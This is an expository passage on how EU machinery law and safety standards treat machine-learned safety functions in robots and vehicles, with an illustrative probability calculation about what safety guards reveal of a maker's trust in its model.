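The strictest rules apply when machine learning provides the safety function. Part A of Annex I lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and similar systems built into a machine. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that an outside body must assess them. For a built-in system, this requirement covers only the learned safety system, not the rest of the machine.

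Conventional person detectors and safety logic units are in Part B. Their makers can assess them themselves if they fully apply harmonised (officially recognised) standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A robot maker that chooses a laser scanner over an AI detector may therefore avoid a compulsory outside assessment. The Part A rule doesn't apply to a learned policy that only moves the robot and has no safety function. The law gives makers a reason to keep learned parts out of safety functions, even if those parts work very well.

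The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving behaviour", and most networks stop changing once training ends. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the phrase can still cover these networks because it depends on a system's capability, not on when the system learned. Under this reading, the phrase would cover many detectors with fixed parameters. Intertek sells assessments, and its interpretation is not a ruling, but a maker that assumes fixed networks are excluded takes a legal risk.

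An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), will move requirements for high-risk systems from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to write them in further legal acts that apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The January 2027 date stays the same. Harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). For now, a maker of a learned safety function may have to pass an outside assessment without a settled standard to build to.

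### How much a guard reveals

A simple calculation shows how weak the evidence from a guard can be. Its figures are illustrative and don't come from a survey. Suppose that 95 per cent of makers who trust their model fit a guard, mostly because standards or customers expect one, and 99 per cent of makers who distrust their model do so. Someone who starts with a 50 per cent belief that a maker distrusts its model, and then sees a guard, should update to

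(0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

Seeing a guard raises the belief that the maker is distrustful by one percentage point. A missing guard would change that belief much more, lowering it to about 17 per cent, because only 1 per cent of distrustful makers leave the guard out, compared with 5 per cent of trusting ones.

The scope of a guard can be better evidence that a maker distrusts its model than the guard's presence. Suppose 60 per cent of distrustful makers and 20 per cent of trusting ones fit a guard that goes well beyond what the rules require. Seeing such a guard would raise the probability that the maker is distrustful from 50 to 75 per cent. An emergency brake that every new car must have is almost no evidence of distrust, whereas NVIDIA's second driving program took years to build and is harder to explain as compliance. It also matters whether a guard covers semantic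 safety as well as physical movement. A maker that leaves semantic safety to its model may trust the model's judgement, or may have found no conventional alternative.

Whether the guard or the model takes precedence when they conflict also indicates how much a maker relies on the model. Letting the guard always override the model is standard engineering. A maker that lets the model override or switch off a conventional guard, as NVIDIA's forklift blueprint does with its AI cameras, relies on the model much more.

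Safety credit is probably the best indicator of a maker's confidence in its model, because a maker that claims it has to defend the model's reliability to an assessor. For example, the inspection of Digit's AI components covers two established safety standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, as well as TR 5469. This is good evidence that Agility expects its human detector to withstand scrutiny, but not that it has the same confidence in the rest of Digit's learned software. A maker that claims no credit for its driving model reveals less, since the model may be in Class III, where TR 5469 offers no route to credit.

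### Standards as a record of judgement

A maker that fits a guard to comply with a standard may reveal little about its own opinion. But engineers write the standards, so a rule that calls for a guard is a record of what the profession thinks it can demonstrate.

A rule that requires an emergency stop on a factory press cannot be evidence about neural networks, but the reply is right about rules written specifically for AI. TR 5469 states that no adequate methods are known for Class III, a judgement that hand-written software does not face in the same form. The Machinery Regulation's criteria for Part A also support the reply, because they require a serious potential risk and at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risk.

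Classification under TR 5469 also depends more on proof than on performance, so a model that drives better than most people could still be in Class III. Models have improved greatly since the report was published in January 2024, but a better model doesn't by itself provide the missing method of proof. Standards also change slowly, and companies with something to sell sit on the committees, so a published rule may lag behind what the best engineers now believe.

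The standards contain much less on inherited behaviour. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles and finds that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model acts in line with human values. It calls the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and for ISO 21448 incomplete for such models. It also raises the problem of a company that deploys a model without access to its internal characteristics. A carmaker that builds on someone else's backbone may be in that position, with the backbone's safety training already in its product but no established way to claim credit for it.
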